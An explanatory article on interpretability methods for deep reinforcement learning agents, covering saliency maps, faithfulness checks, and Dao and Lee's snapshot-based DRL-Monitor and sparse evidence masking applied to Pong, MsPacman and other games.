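# Sparse evidence explanations of deep reinforcement learning agents

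## What it means to explain an action by a few pieces of evidence

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to act by trial and error. The resulting program, the agent, receives observations from an environment, responds to each with an action, and collects reward when it does well. Such agents play video games and control simulated robots, but it is hard to tell why they choose an action, because the network computes it from pixels using a large set of unlabelled learned numbers. Sparse evidence explanations account for an agent's behaviour by pointing to a few things a person can look at, such as remembered frames, patches of the current image, or moments of an episode (one run of the task from start to finish). The name comes from a line of work by Giang Dao, Minwoo Lee and colleagues. Dao's doctoral thesis, *Snapshot-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), proposes keeping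 a small number of important samples as the "evidence" for what a network does, so that nobody has to analyse the whole dataset.

### A frame of Pong and the choice "up"

Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, is a convenient example because its screen shows only two paddles, a ball and a score. The agent controls the right-hand paddle, gains a point when the ball gets past the opponent and loses one when the ball gets past its own paddle. Suppose the ball is coming in high, the agent presses "up", and we want to know why.

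Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play Pong and six other Atari games from the picture alone. The reward was the change in the score. The input was the last four frames, in grey and cropped to 84 by 84 pixels, because a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, stresses that the network uses no hand-crafted features to get from pixels to joystick actions. This also makes its actions hard to explain, since it has no quantity labelled "height of the ball" that anyone could read off.

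The agent's policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that it takes action a in state s, which here is the stack of four frames. A value function estimates future reward. V(s) is the estimate for state s if the agent keeps following its policy, and Q(s, a) is the estimate if it takes action a first. Both add up future rewards as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is slightly below 1, so that earlier rewards count for more.

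The deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and Hassabis (2015) outputs one Q-value for each action. The agent takes the action with the highest value, apart from occasional random moves to explore. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* reports these values during a Pong rally. As the paddle started towards the ball, the value of "up" stayed high and the value of "down" fell to −0.9, close to the −1 reward for losing the ball. When the ball reached the opponent's edge of the screen, the values of all the actions reflected the point the agent was about to score.

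A DQN agent pressed "up" because Q(s, up) was the largest of its Q-values. But a Q-value reflects both how good the situation is and how good the action is, and the choice depends only on the second. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), isolates the second. At the end of that rally, the ball's position strongly affected the Q-values but presumably had almost no effect on the choice, since no action could alter the result. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) ran into the same ambiguity in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, when they compared five ways of marking the pixels that matter to DQN agents. Four of them regularly marked the on-screen score, which is a good indicator of how the game is going. The method that isolates the effect on the chosen action never did so in the maps they looked at.

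Other agents learn the policy itself. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, whose agents have an actor, which gives the probabilities π(a | s), and a critic, which estimates V(s). For the Pong frame, the actor might give "up" a probability of 0.9 and the critic might estimate the state's value at 0.6. The critic's estimates are used only during training. The algorithm adds the reward that followed an action to the critic's estimate for the state reached some steps later, then subtracts its estimate for the starting state. The result is the advantage estimate Â, and training makes the action more probable if Â is positive and less probable if it is negative. PPO's contribution is to discourage large changes in this probability. It maximises the average of min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â), where ρ is the action's new probability divided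 by its old one and ε is, for example, 0.2. This removes the incentive to push ρ further once it has left the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε in the direction that Â favours.

Once a PPO agent is trained, deleting its critic would not change how it plays. An explanation of the agent's values therefore explains a forecast, and may not explain why the actor chose "up". The forecast and the choice are usually related. As *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, agents that work from images tend to share parameters between the policy and value networks, so that one latent vector (the list of numbers into which the inner layers turn the frame) can feed both. But the actor and critic may use different parts of that vector. A method therefore has to address the actor to explain a PPO agent's choice, whereas for DQN it is enough to explain the differences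 between Q-values.

### Examples, regions and moments

Evidence for "up" can consist of past examples. The explanation is then a handful of stored frames, perhaps with the ball high and the paddle below it. These frames, which Dao calls snapshots, show which earlier situations the agent treats like the present one. The viewer has to work out what the stored frames and the present one have in common.

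The evidence can also consist of regions of the current image. An explanation of this kind identifies the parts of the screen that the choice depends on, which might include the ball and the agent's own paddle but not the opponent's. It does not show how the network uses them. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, a review of 189 studies, remarks that methods of this type are mostly limited to showing where the agent looks.

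Moments of an episode, used as evidence, explain a result rather than a single choice. Mnih and colleagues point out that feedback about an action may arrive thousands of time steps after it. When an agent loses a point in Pong, the mistake may be a weak return well before the ball went out, and a method that picks out decisive steps tries to find that return. This can identify which press of "up" is worth examining, but it doesn't explain why the agent pressed "up" at that step.

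In "sparse evidence", the word "evidence" has its everyday sense. In Bayesian statistics it also means the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that a model gives to the observed data, averaged over all settings of the model's parameters. The two senses can be confused in this literature. Both appear in Dao's work, which selects snapshots by sparse Bayesian learning, in particular with the relevance vector machine, a regression method that predicts from a few automatically selected training examples. Fitting such a model means maximising the marginal likelihood. A high marginal likelihood indicates that the model suits the data, but it does not show that any stored frame is a reason for an action.

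### Why few pieces, and at what price

The main argument for sparsity is that human attention is limited. Bekkemoen defines a sparse explanation as one that is small and compact, since fewer components are easier to inspect. The DQN agents of 2013 trained on 10 million frames and kept the latest million in memory. A person can study ten frames carefully but will not study ten thousand. Dao makes the same complaint about explaining a network one input at a time, because anyone checking its reasoning must go through many pictures, and the effort grows with the data.

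Keeping an explanation small can conflict with making it complete. Bekkemoen lists completeness (whether an explanation conveys every factor relevant to the decision) as a separate property. If "up" depends on the ball, the agent's paddle and the opponent's position, an explanation limited to one region has to leave out two of them. Dao describes a different trade-off, between the network's accuracy and robustness and the simplicity of its interpretation, since the most accurate network is not guaranteed to be easy to interpret.

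Redundant inputs can make a small explanation misleading. The ball appears in all four frames of the DQN input, so a method that looks for the smallest sufficient set may select one copy more or less arbitrarily, and a viewer may then assume the other three are irrelevant. Small sets can also leave out important cases. Ten snapshots that cover ordinary play well may omit the rare position in which the agent fails, which is often the one somebody wants explained.

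### Faithful, or only convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that researchers often conflate: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness (called fidelity in many papers), which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. For example, a Pong frame with the ball highlighted is a very plausible explanation of an agent's choice to move up, but a short program that finds the ball could produce the same image without using the agent's network.

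Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in tests of faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Huber and colleagues likewise warn that user studies might only measure how convincing a saliency map looks. Comparing explanations with human answers has the same problem. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that classify text, treats agreement with the passages people would choose as a sign of plausibility, but this agreement does not establish that the model relied on those passages. User studies still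 matter because an explanation is no help if nobody can use it, but they do not test faithfulness.

There are three usual checks on faithfulness:

- If the explanation is itself a small model that can compute an output (a surrogate), does it reproduce the agent's output?
- If the agent sees only the evidence, does it still press "up"?
- If someone removes the evidence from the input, does the action change?

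Researchers working on text models call the check that keeps only the evidence "sufficiency" and the check that removes it "comprehensiveness." *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes both as changes in the model's confidence, which should be small when only the evidence remains and large when the evidence is removed.

Each check rests on an assumption that can fail. A surrogate may match every output but compute it differently, so counting the match as faithfulness assumes that models with the same predictions reason in the same way. Keeping and removing parts works cleanly only if the parts contribute independently. The four copies of the ball do not, since the action may not change when one is erased and the other three remain. A frame with half its content missing is also unlike anything the agent saw in training. The scores can also be manipulated. *ERASER* uses sufficiency and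 comprehensiveness, and *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports that an add-on designed to game them raised one method's comprehensiveness from 0.13 to 0.61 on one dataset, while the model's accuracy score stayed at 58.2.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation could be strictly faithful, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information. For some inputs, it will deviate from what the model does. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, on which tasks and for which inputs. That seems the right standard, particularly for sparse explanations, which deliberately leave out a lot.

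### Saliency maps

Before researchers trained models to select evidence, the usual visual explanation was the saliency map, an image that marks how much each part of the input affects the output. The simplest version uses the gradient: for an output f and a pixel xᵢ, the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ measures how much f would change if the pixel changed very slightly. Gradient maps take little compute and are clearly defined, but they are often hard to read. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) attributes this to the changes a gradient describes, which tend to produce images that don't look like real game frames.

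They used a perturbation instead: alter a patch of the frame and see what happens to the output. Covering the patch with a grey square would add an edge and a colour that were not there before, so they blurred it. Around each chosen point, a bell-shaped weight M blends the frame I with a blurred copy B:

I′ = I · (1 − M) + B · M

If the point lies on the ball, the blend gives the network less precise information about where the ball is. The agent processes both versions of the frame, and the saliency of the point for the actor is ½‖z − z′‖², where z and z′ are the actor's raw scores for the actions before and after the blur. For the critic, it is ½(V − V′)². Repeating this at every fifth pixel of an 80 by 80 frame takes about 256 altered frames for one map.

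One of the Pong agents studied by Greydanus and colleagues beat the game's built-in opponent over 95% of the time. While the ball approached and the agent moved its paddle into position, the map highlighted little besides that paddle, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise routine against an opponent whose movements are fully deterministic. They may well be right, but the network also had a memory of earlier frames, and the blur changed only the current one. The ball could therefore be missing from the map because the agent had already worked out where it was going. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) lists the claim that the agent learned a precise routine among those made without an experiment to test them.

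Another of their tests is more persuasive because the answer was known in advance. They added "hint pixels" to the frames that revealed an expert agent's move, and trained one set of agents with true hints and another with random ones. They could not tell the two sets apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games. In a survey of 31 students, the share who picked the agent without true hints as the more robust one rose from 35.5% to 58.1% after the students saw the maps. The maps also showed that the regions most salient to the actor, which chooses moves, are generally very different from those most salient to the critic, which forecasts reward.

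Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019), in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, returned to gradients but took them at the last convolutional layer, where each feature map keeps a rough spatial layout. They used Grad-CAM, which averages the gradient of the chosen action's score over each feature map, weights the map by that average, adds up the weighted maps and stretches the result over the frame. They call the highlighted regions the evidence for the action, and they explain only the actor. In Pong they compared an agent trained on 500,000 frames with one trained on at least 40 million. The less trained agent followed the ball, and in several frames the highlight was on the ball as the agent moved up to meet it. The fully trained agent won its rounds with the same shot each time and seemed not to react to the ball for most of the rally. This fits what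 Greydanus and colleagues saw in their strong agent, but both groups were interpreting frames they had picked by hand.

Both techniques score the whole image in every frame. Neither limits how much of the image can be highlighted or requires the highlighted part to be enough to produce the action. The viewer has to decide how much of the highlighted area counts as evidence in each frame, and Greydanus and colleagues worked from videos of 2,000 frames per episode. The learned methods add both requirements to the training objective, which favors using few pieces of evidence and penalizes failure to reproduce the agent's output. Dao and Lee started with remembered frames and left pixels for later.

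## DRL-Monitor: a few stored frames that reproduce an agent's values

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Monitor for Snapshot Recording* (Dao, Mishra and Lee, 2018) attaches a second, much simpler model, DRL-Monitor, to a deep Q-network while the network learns to play. DRL-Monitor estimates the agent's Q-values by comparing the current situation with a limited set of past ones, called snapshots. Each snapshot consists of a frame, its action and a weight. For example, given a frame of Pong and the action "up", the monitor finds the stored frames most like the current one, and their weights determine how much each raises or lowers the estimate. Whether this explains the agent depends on how the monitor picks its snapshots and how closely its estimates match the network's.

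### Lee's snapshot memory

*Sparse Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, 2017) had used snapshots a year earlier to make learning more stable. A neural network that trains on a biased sequence of recent experience fits it quickly and loses what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Lee instead estimated value with a relevance vector machine and kept the examples it selected as a memory that grew during training. In one test with a continuous state, this method used an average of 19.6 examples per run, while a rival Bayesian method used between 41 and 45 and failed to learn.

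Lee's hardest task was controlling a simulated octopus arm with ten compartments, whose muscles could contract by any amount. The trained agent's memory held 21 examples, and Lee found two core actions among them. The stored examples tended to sit at the peaks of the estimated value function, meaning they were the situations and actions the agent rated highest. Lee suggested that reviewing these examples could help people analyse a problem or its solution, but most of the thesis is about learning faster and forgetting less.

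In Lee's agents, the snapshots make up the value function, so deleting one changes the estimates and may change how the agent acts. But the method needs hand-made features as input, as Dao and colleagues point out, so it can't play Atari from the screen. DRL-Monitor avoids this limitation by using a neural network to play, so deleting all the snapshots from a trained agent would not change its play.

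### How a relevance vector machine chooses its examples

Tipping (2001), in *Sparse Bayesian Learning and the Relevance Vector Machine*, starts from N examples, each with an input xₙ and a target tₙ. For the monitor, the input is a situation together with an action, and the target is the agent's Q-value for that pair. A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. With the kernels used here, it is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for very different ones. The prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the examples:

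y(x) = w₁k(x, x₁) + w₂k(x, x₂) + … + w_N k(x, x_N)

Tipping also adds a constant, which Dao and colleagues leave out. The matrix Φ holds the similarity between each pair of examples, and its column φᵢ lists each example's similarity to example i.

A model with one weight per example can fit noise perfectly. To prevent this, Tipping gives each weight a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 1/αᵢ, where αᵢ is the weight's precision. If αᵢ is small, the weight can move far from zero to fit the data. If αᵢ is infinite, the weight is zero and example i has no effect on the model's output.

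For given precisions and a given noise variance σ², the weights have a Gaussian posterior distribution with covariance Σ and mean μ:

Σ = (σ⁻²ΦᵀΦ + A)⁻¹

μ = σ⁻²ΣΦᵀt

Here A is the diagonal matrix of the precisions and t is the list of targets. The means in μ serve as the weights, and Σ describes how uncertain they are.

The precisions therefore determine which examples the model keeps. Tipping chooses them to maximise the marginal likelihood, which for the targets t is a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance C = σ²I + ΦA⁻¹Φᵀ. In practice, many precisions grew without limit during the maximisation, which removed their examples from the model. Tipping calls the remaining examples "relevance vectors".

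Faul and Tipping, in *Analysis of Sparse Bayesian Learning*, worked out when this happens. They separated the contribution of a single example:

C = C₋ᵢ + αᵢ⁻¹φᵢφᵢᵀ

C₋ᵢ is the covariance without example i. (Dao's thesis misprints C₋ᵢ, with α where 1/α belongs, so anyone who wants to recompute the method should start from Faul and Tipping.) Two numbers then summarise what example i has to offer:

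sᵢ = φᵢᵀC₋ᵢ⁻¹φᵢ

qᵢ = φᵢᵀC₋ᵢ⁻¹t

The quality factor q measures how well the example explains the part of the targets that the other examples do not. The sparsity factor s measures the penalty for including it. Each added example widens the range of targets the model can produce, which lowers the probability it can assign to the observed targets.

The part of the log marginal likelihood that depends on αᵢ is ½[log αᵢ − log(αᵢ + sᵢ) + qᵢ²/(αᵢ + sᵢ)]. Faul and Tipping showed that it has a single maximum. If qᵢ² is greater than sᵢ, the maximum is at αᵢ = sᵢ²/(qᵢ² − sᵢ). Otherwise it is at infinity, so an example stays in the model only if qᵢ² exceeds sᵢ.

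This test is fairly lenient. If the model without example i is already correct, then q is random, with mean zero and variance s, and the rule admits the example whenever q is more than one standard deviation from zero. That happens by chance about 32% of the time, so we should expect the rule to admit some unnecessary examples.

Tipping and Faul (2003), in *Fast Marginal Likelihood Maximisation for Sparse Bayesian Models*, turned the rule into an algorithm that adds and deletes examples one at a time. Tipping, in *Sparse Bayesian Models*, a set of lecture slides, gives the steps. The algorithm picks an example and computes q² − s, which leads to one of three updates:

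- If the result is positive and the example is outside the model, add it.
- If the result is positive and the example is already in the model, recompute its α.
- If the result is zero or negative and the example is in the model, delete it.

It then updates the noise variance, if that is unknown, recalculates every s and q, and repeats until nothing changes. With 1,000 examples, Tipping's regression took about 14 seconds this way, compared with more than four minutes for the original procedure. Speed matters for a monitor that has to refit its model repeatedly while the agent trains.

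### Three frames, worked through

In an example that leaves out actions for now, the agent assigns the values 10, 9 and 3 to three frames. Frames 1 and 2 are nearly the same, with a similarity of 0.9. The other pairs have a similarity of 0.1, and the noise variance is 1. This gives φ₁ = (1, 0.9, 0.1), φ₂ = (0.9, 1, 0.1), φ₃ = (0.1, 0.1, 1) and t = (10, 9, 3).

While the model is empty, C is the identity matrix, so q and s are simple products. For frame 1, q = 10 + 8.1 + 0.3 = 18.4 and s = 1 + 0.81 + 0.01 = 1.82. All three frames pass the test, but frame 1 raises the marginal likelihood most, so it enters the model first. Its precision is α₁ = 1.82² / (338.56 − 1.82) ≈ 0.0098, so the prior barely constrains its weight.

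The other two frames are now worth adding only if they explain something that frame 1 doesn't. With only frame 1 in the model, C⁻¹ = I − φ₁φ₁ᵀ / (α₁ + 1.82). For frame 2, φ₁ᵀφ₂ = 1.81, so s = 1.82 − 1.81² / 1.8298 ≈ 0.030 and q = 18.3 − 1.81 × 18.4 / 1.8298 ≈ 0.099.

| Frame | q² in the empty model | s in the empty model | q² after frame 1 enters | s after frame 1 enters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
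| 1 | 338.6 | 1.82 | – | – | enters first |
| 2 | 334.9 | 1.82 | 0.010 | 0.030 | stays out |
| 3 | 24.0 | 1.02 | 3.94 | 0.97 | enters |

Frame 2 was initially almost as good a candidate as frame 1, but it has almost nothing left to contribute. Frame 3 has a much lower value but is still added, because the model has no other way to account for it.

Once the precisions converge, the weights are 9.81 for frame 1 and 1.53 for frame 3. The model predicts 9.96, 8.98 and 2.51 for the three frames. Its estimate for frame 2 is the sum of 0.9 × 9.81 = 8.83 from frame 1 and 0.15 from frame 3. This breakdown is exact because the model has no other terms, which is the approach's main attraction. Few methods for explaining a neural network can list every contribution to an output, though the output here is the monitor's, not the network's.

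The choice between nearly identical frames is almost as arbitrary as the choice among the four copies of the ball in DQN's input. Tipping considers the extreme case of two identical basis functions, where the marginal likelihood has no unique maximum and any split of the weight between them gives the same predictions. In the three-frame example, the method chooses frame 1 over frame 2 only because frame 1's value is slightly higher.

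The starting example need not determine the result, because the algorithm can remove it later. Dao's thesis describes starting from a random example, which could be frame 2. If the algorithm examines frame 1 next, it adds frame 1 (0.090 against 0.030) and then removes frame 2, which now fails the test (0.022 against 0.034). In one of Tipping's demonstrations, with 5,120 candidates, the algorithm made 107 additions and 96 deletions before it settled on 12 basis functions.

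A frame can have a negative weight even when the agent doesn't expect to lose from there. Suppose frame 2 has the value 5 instead of 9. Frames 1 and 3 alone would put it at about 7.2, because it looks so much like frame 1. Frame 2 passes the test (0.087 against 0.036) and is added with a negative weight, which brings the estimate back down. The weight is negative because frame 2 has a lower value than its neighbour, frame 1, though its value is still higher than frame 3's.

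The model's error bars are also easy to misread, because they are narrowest for frames unlike any retained example. The variance of a prediction is σ² + φᵀΣφ, where φ now lists the new input's similarities to the retained examples. The variance is about 1.44 for frame 2 in the original example. For a frame that resembles no retained example, all the similarities are zero, so the model predicts a value of 0 with a variance of only 1. Tipping warns that the error bars need careful interpretation, and they would mislead anyone hoping to use them to spot unfamiliar situations.

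### Attaching the model to a deep Q-network

Dao and colleagues tested the monitor on a Double DQN agent. Double DQN is a variant of DQN that selects the best next action with one network and evaluates it with another. The monitor reads the latent vector p that the convolutional layers produce, just before the layers that compute the Q-values. It also needs actions in a form that allows distances, so Dao and colleagues gave each one coordinates: left is (−1, 0), right is (1, 0), up is (0, 1) and down is (0, −1). The kernel multiplies one similarity for the latent vectors by another for the actions:

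k(x, xᵢ) = k_s(p, pᵢ) × k_a(a, aᵢ)

Both factors are radial basis functions, usually written as exp(−γ × squared distance). Their product is high only if the situation and the action both match. Dao's later experiments set γ = 1 for actions, which gives "left" and "up" a similarity of about 0.14, and "left" and "right" about 0.02. The same frame with two different actions therefore counts as two quite different examples. This lets the monitor keep separate evidence for "up" and "down", but it also increases the number of snapshots. Dao and Lee dropped the action from the kernel in 2021 to reduce that number.

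Comparing latent vectors is better than comparing pixels because the rest of the network computes the Q-values from the latent vector alone. Two frames with nearly identical latent vectors must therefore get nearly identical Q-values, even if they look different on the screen. A snapshot whose similarity to the current frame is close to 1 resembles it in the features that determine the Q-values, but a similarity of 0.5 doesn't guarantee this.

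After each fit, a filter checks whether the regression worked. The snapshots go forward only if

√Σ(Q̂ᵢ − Qᵢ)² < τ × √Σ(Q̄ − Qᵢ)²

where Q̂ᵢ is the monitor's estimate, Qᵢ is the agent's value and Q̄ is the average of the agent's values. The right-hand side is the error of a trivial model that always predicts the average, scaled down by τ. Dao and colleagues set τ to 0.5 for a maze and 0.1 for the Atari games. In terms of squared error, an accepted fit leaves less than 25% of the variation in the maze unexplained, and less than 1% in the games. That is a demanding standard for the games, although Dao and colleagues describe no separate set of samples for the check, and a model usually fits the data it trained on better than new data.

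The snapshots that pass go into permanent storage. If a new candidate has a similarity above 0.99 to a stored snapshot, the monitor doesn't add it but updates the stored weight:

wᵢ ← (1 − c)wᵢ + c Σⱼ k(xⱼ, xᵢ)wⱼ

The sum is over the new candidates that resemble snapshot i. In all the experiments c was 1, so their weights completely replace the old one. Under these rules, a stored weight changes only when a new fit retains that snapshot or a near-copy, so the store can contain weights from different stages of training. The filter checks the accuracy of each fit, but the method has no similar check for the store as a whole.

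Dao and colleagues draw actions with positive weights in green and those with negative weights in red, and they interpret some of the red ones as harmful moves that the agent has learned to avoid. This is reasonable for an isolated snapshot, because its weight has the same sign as its value. When snapshots are close together, a red arrow may only be a correction to a neighbour, as with frame 2 above. Printing the agent's own Q-value next to each snapshot would distinguish the two cases.

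### What the snapshots showed

The maze is an 8 by 8 grid that the agent sees as an image. The agent loses 1 point for each move and 5 for bumping into an obstacle or the edge, and earns 30 for reaching the goal. Early and midway through training, the active snapshots (those with weights not close to zero) included some with negative weights. After training converged, only snapshots with positive weights remained active, and their weights rose along the path towards the goal.

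Dao and colleagues attribute the disappearance of the negative snapshots to the contents of the replay buffer, the memory of recent experience from which the agent trains. A competent agent rarely hits walls, so the buffer fills with good moves. The explanation makes sense, but it also means the snapshots depend on the agent's recent behavior as well as on what it has learned. The network may still assign a low value to walking into a wall even if no active snapshot shows this.

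From its usual starting point, the trained agent took the best route, and the three snapshots most similar to its position at each junction showed the right decision. When it started from a place it had seldom explored, it took a longer route, and the snapshots showed where it turned the wrong way. Training always began at the top left, so the agent had little experience of the right-hand side, and the snapshots there had low weights.

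This is encouraging, and readers can check it because Dao and colleagues plotted the highest Q-value at every position in the maze. The heavy snapshots lie where the values are high. But a maze with 64 squares and four actions has at most 256 combinations, few enough to inspect without a sparse explanation.

Pong is more demanding. By the end of training, the store held 764 snapshots, of which 221 were active. Dao and colleagues looked at the three snapshots with the largest weights at several stages:

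- After 300,000 iterations, they showed situations that led directly to losing a point.
- After 1.5 million, they showed the agent catching the ball when it was already close.
- After 1.9 million, they also showed how to move while the ball was still far away.

The sequence matches the agent's rising score and is a plausible account of how the agent improved. But it rests on three frames per stage and on the paper's own interpretation of each frame.

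For a single moment of play, DRL-Monitor displayed the three active snapshots most similar to the current frame. At one point in a winning rally, all three showed nearly the same position, just before the agent hit the ball with the edge of its paddle and sent it down past the opponent. The researchers took this as a sign that the agent was repeating a well-practised shot. This agrees with the fixed routines that Greydanus and colleagues and Weitkamp and colleagues described for their strong Pong agents.

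Ranking snapshots by similarity ignores their weights. A snapshot's contribution to the estimate is its weight times its similarity, so one with a similarity of 0.5 and a weight of 10 contributes far more than one with a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 1. The three frames displayed may therefore not be the three that contribute most to the estimate. DRL-Monitor could have shown the exact contributions without extra work, since they were already available.

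In MsPacman, the store grew to 993 snapshots, 236 of them active. Dao and colleagues used a few of these to suggest why the agent played poorly. In both games, fewer than a third of the stored snapshots were active at the end, but more than 200 frames, each with an action and a signed weight, is still a lot to study.

### Snapshots as training data

Dao's thesis also uses the snapshots to improve the agent. A DQN agent normally draws its training batches at random from the replay buffer. In Relevant Experience Replay, the monitor fits its model to the last 256 experiences every 256 steps and tags those that end up with a finite α. Each training batch of 64 then takes half its experiences from the tagged set and half from the rest.

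Dao compared this with ordinary replay and with prioritized replay, which favours experiences where the agent's value estimate was furthest off. The test covered 11 Atari games with 12 million steps of training each. Relevant Experience Replay beat ordinary replay by an average of 47%. The advantage typically appeared after about 400,000 steps, which Dao attributes to the time the network needs to form useful latent vectors. Final scores in Pong and Freeway did not improve because ordinary replay already reached the maximum.

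The 47% figure may be unreliable because most of it comes from single training runs, and runs of the same algorithm can differ widely. Dao repeated the comparison five times in two games, Boxing and Enduro, and the differences between the three methods were statistically significant in both (p = 0.000084 and p = 0.0012). The calculation can also exaggerate small gains, since Dao subtracts a human player's score from both agents' scores and then divides the new agent's result by the ordinary agent's. If the human scores 10, the ordinary agent 12 and the new one 13, the ratio is 3 to 2, a gain of 50%, although the score rose by only about 8%.

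The replay buffer was also small, with 10,000 experiences compared with 50,000 in the 2018 experiments. Dao acknowledges that this put prioritized replay at a disadvantage, because important experiences were pushed out sooner. The results in Boxing and Enduro are good evidence that the tagging helps when the buffer is small. It is not known whether it would help as much with a buffer of ordinary size.

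The thesis also applies snapshots to continual learning, where an agent must learn a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. The tasks were five versions each of two simple games. In Catcher, the agent catches fruit, which fell faster with each version. In Flappy Bird, the gap between the pipes narrowed. After each task of 25,000 steps, the monitor selected snapshots and stored them with their latent vectors. During later tasks, the training objective included the term Σ(l − g(s))², where l is a snapshot's stored latent vector and g(s) is the network's current vector for the same frame. This term penalises the network for changing how it represents the old snapshots. The agent also kept training its Q-values on them.

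Dao reports consistently better scores than Meta-Experience Replay, an established method for the same problem, although the learning curves come from a single training run per game. The agent kept improving at old tasks while training on new ones. When Dao continued training without the snapshot terms, performance dropped when the task changed and recovered when a familiar task returned.

The monitor kept between 755 and 1,363 snapshots per task in Catcher and around 1,600 per task in Flappy Bird, or roughly 3% to 7% of the samples. Over five tasks, that adds up to 5,557 snapshots in Catcher and 8,180 in Flappy Bird, which is small for a training set but far too many for an explanation.

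### Why better training does not make the explanation faithful

Dao presents the replay results as a test of whether the monitor can identify significant experiences, and the gains from replaying the snapshots support the claim that it can. They don't establish that the snapshots explain the agent's later decisions, because an experience can matter for learning without being a reason for a later decision.

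Prioritized replay, for example, can speed up learning by selecting experiences that the network currently gets wrong, since it has the most left to learn from them. But a list of the network's worst errors would be a poor explanation of why it pressed "up".

The gains may also come from the variety of the tagged frames. Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, so a replay buffer is full of near-copies, which the relevance vector machine is good at skipping. Any method that chose varied frames might have helped as much. Dao compared the tagging with ordinary and prioritized replay, but not with tagging the same number of experiences at random or picking frames only because they differed from one another. Without those comparisons, it is hard to say whether the monitor's model of the Q-values contributed anything.

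Dao and colleagues motivate the snapshots with an analogy: people recall relevant past experiences when they meet a new problem. A trained Q-network, however, computes its values only from the current frames and its learned weights, with no access to the replay buffer or the snapshot store. In continual learning, the snapshots do influence the network during training, because the training objective holds it to its earlier treatment of them. Training without them would probably have produced a different network. But this doesn't establish that the agent's choice in a given frame depends on the three snapshots displayed beside it.

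Because the kernel includes the action, the monitor can estimate a Q-value for each of Pong's six actions in a frame it has never seen. Dao and colleagues could therefore have tested directly how often its highest estimate matches the agent's choice. They report no such figure, and it can't be inferred from the accuracy of the fit. Suppose the Q-values in a batch have a standard deviation of 0.5. With τ at 0.1, the filter accepts a typical error of up to 0.05. If the agent's Q-values are 0.62 for "up" and 0.60 for "down", the monitor could easily rank them the wrong way round and still pass. This problem is likely to be common in Pong, where the choice of action makes little difference to the expected score for much of a rally.

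I would also want to see the selected snapshots compared with random ones. The test would draw 221 state-action pairs at random from the replay buffer, refit their weights and measure how well they reproduce the agent's values and choices. If they do about as well as the monitor's 221, the selected snapshots are convenient reference points for a regression, and we have no more grounds to call them the agent's reasons than the random ones.

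## Fewer frames through masking: the sparse evidence method of 2021

DRL-Monitor ended its Pong run with 764 stored frames, far more than anyone would want to study. *Learning Sparse Evidence-Driven Interpretation to Understand Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Dao, Huff and Lee, 2021) aims to cut that number while losing as little information as possible. The motive was practical, since Dao and Lee had already noted in a survey, *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020), that reducing the amount of analysis would also reduce the time people spend evaluating an explanation. Dao's thesis reuses the text of the 2021 paper as a chapter.

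The 2021 method fits the agent's state values instead of its Q-values, so it compares frames without considering the action. It also blacks out the parts of each frame that contribute little to the chosen action, so frames with different backgrounds can become alike. The resulting sets of frames are much smaller, but they account for the agent's forecast of reward, which in this kind of agent is separate from its choice of action.

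### From Q-values to state values

Dao blames the large number of snapshots on DRL-Monitor's kernel, which treated the same scene with two different actions as two examples. An agent that jitters its paddle while it waits for the ball can fill the store with copies of one scene.

To avoid this, Dao trains the agent with PPO, which estimates V(s) and has no need of Q-values. The network turns a short sequence of game images, s, into a latent vector z = f(s). A final linear layer computes both the critic's value V(s) and the actor's output from z. (The training objective printed in the chapter is an ordinary actor-critic loss without PPO's clipping, so anyone repeating the experiment should take the objective from the PPO paper.)

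The relevance vector machine then works as before, with z as its input and V as its target. Each state has a single V, whichever action the agent takes next.

Dao also replaced the radial basis function of 2018 with a linear kernel, k(z, zᵢ) = zᵀzᵢ, which multiplies the two latent vectors number by number and adds up the results. The fitting stops when the root mean squared error between the model's values and the network's falls below 0.1. If that doesn't happen within 2,000 steps, the algorithm stops and records the snapshots it has.

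### Building the mask

The mask depends on the actor. If the agent chose action a in state s, and L₀(s) is the output of the network's first convolutional layer, Dao computes

r = (1/N) Σ ∂π(a | s) / ∂L₀(s + ε), with ε drawn from N(0, λ)

g = r × L₀(s)

M = 1 where (g − min g) / (max g − min g) ≥ τ, and 0 elsewhere

The derivative measures how much the probability of the chosen action would change if one of the layer's outputs rose slightly. These derivatives are noisy, so Dao averages them over N copies of the input, each with a little random noise added (λ = 0.15), a technique from SmoothGrad, an earlier saliency method. Multiplying the average by the layer's output gives g, which is high where the layer responds strongly and its response makes the action more likely. The last line rescales g from 0 to 1 and cuts it at the threshold τ, which is unrelated to the τ in DRL-Monitor's filter.

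The network then processes the masked input, and z = f(M × s) replaces the original latent vector in the relevance vector machine.

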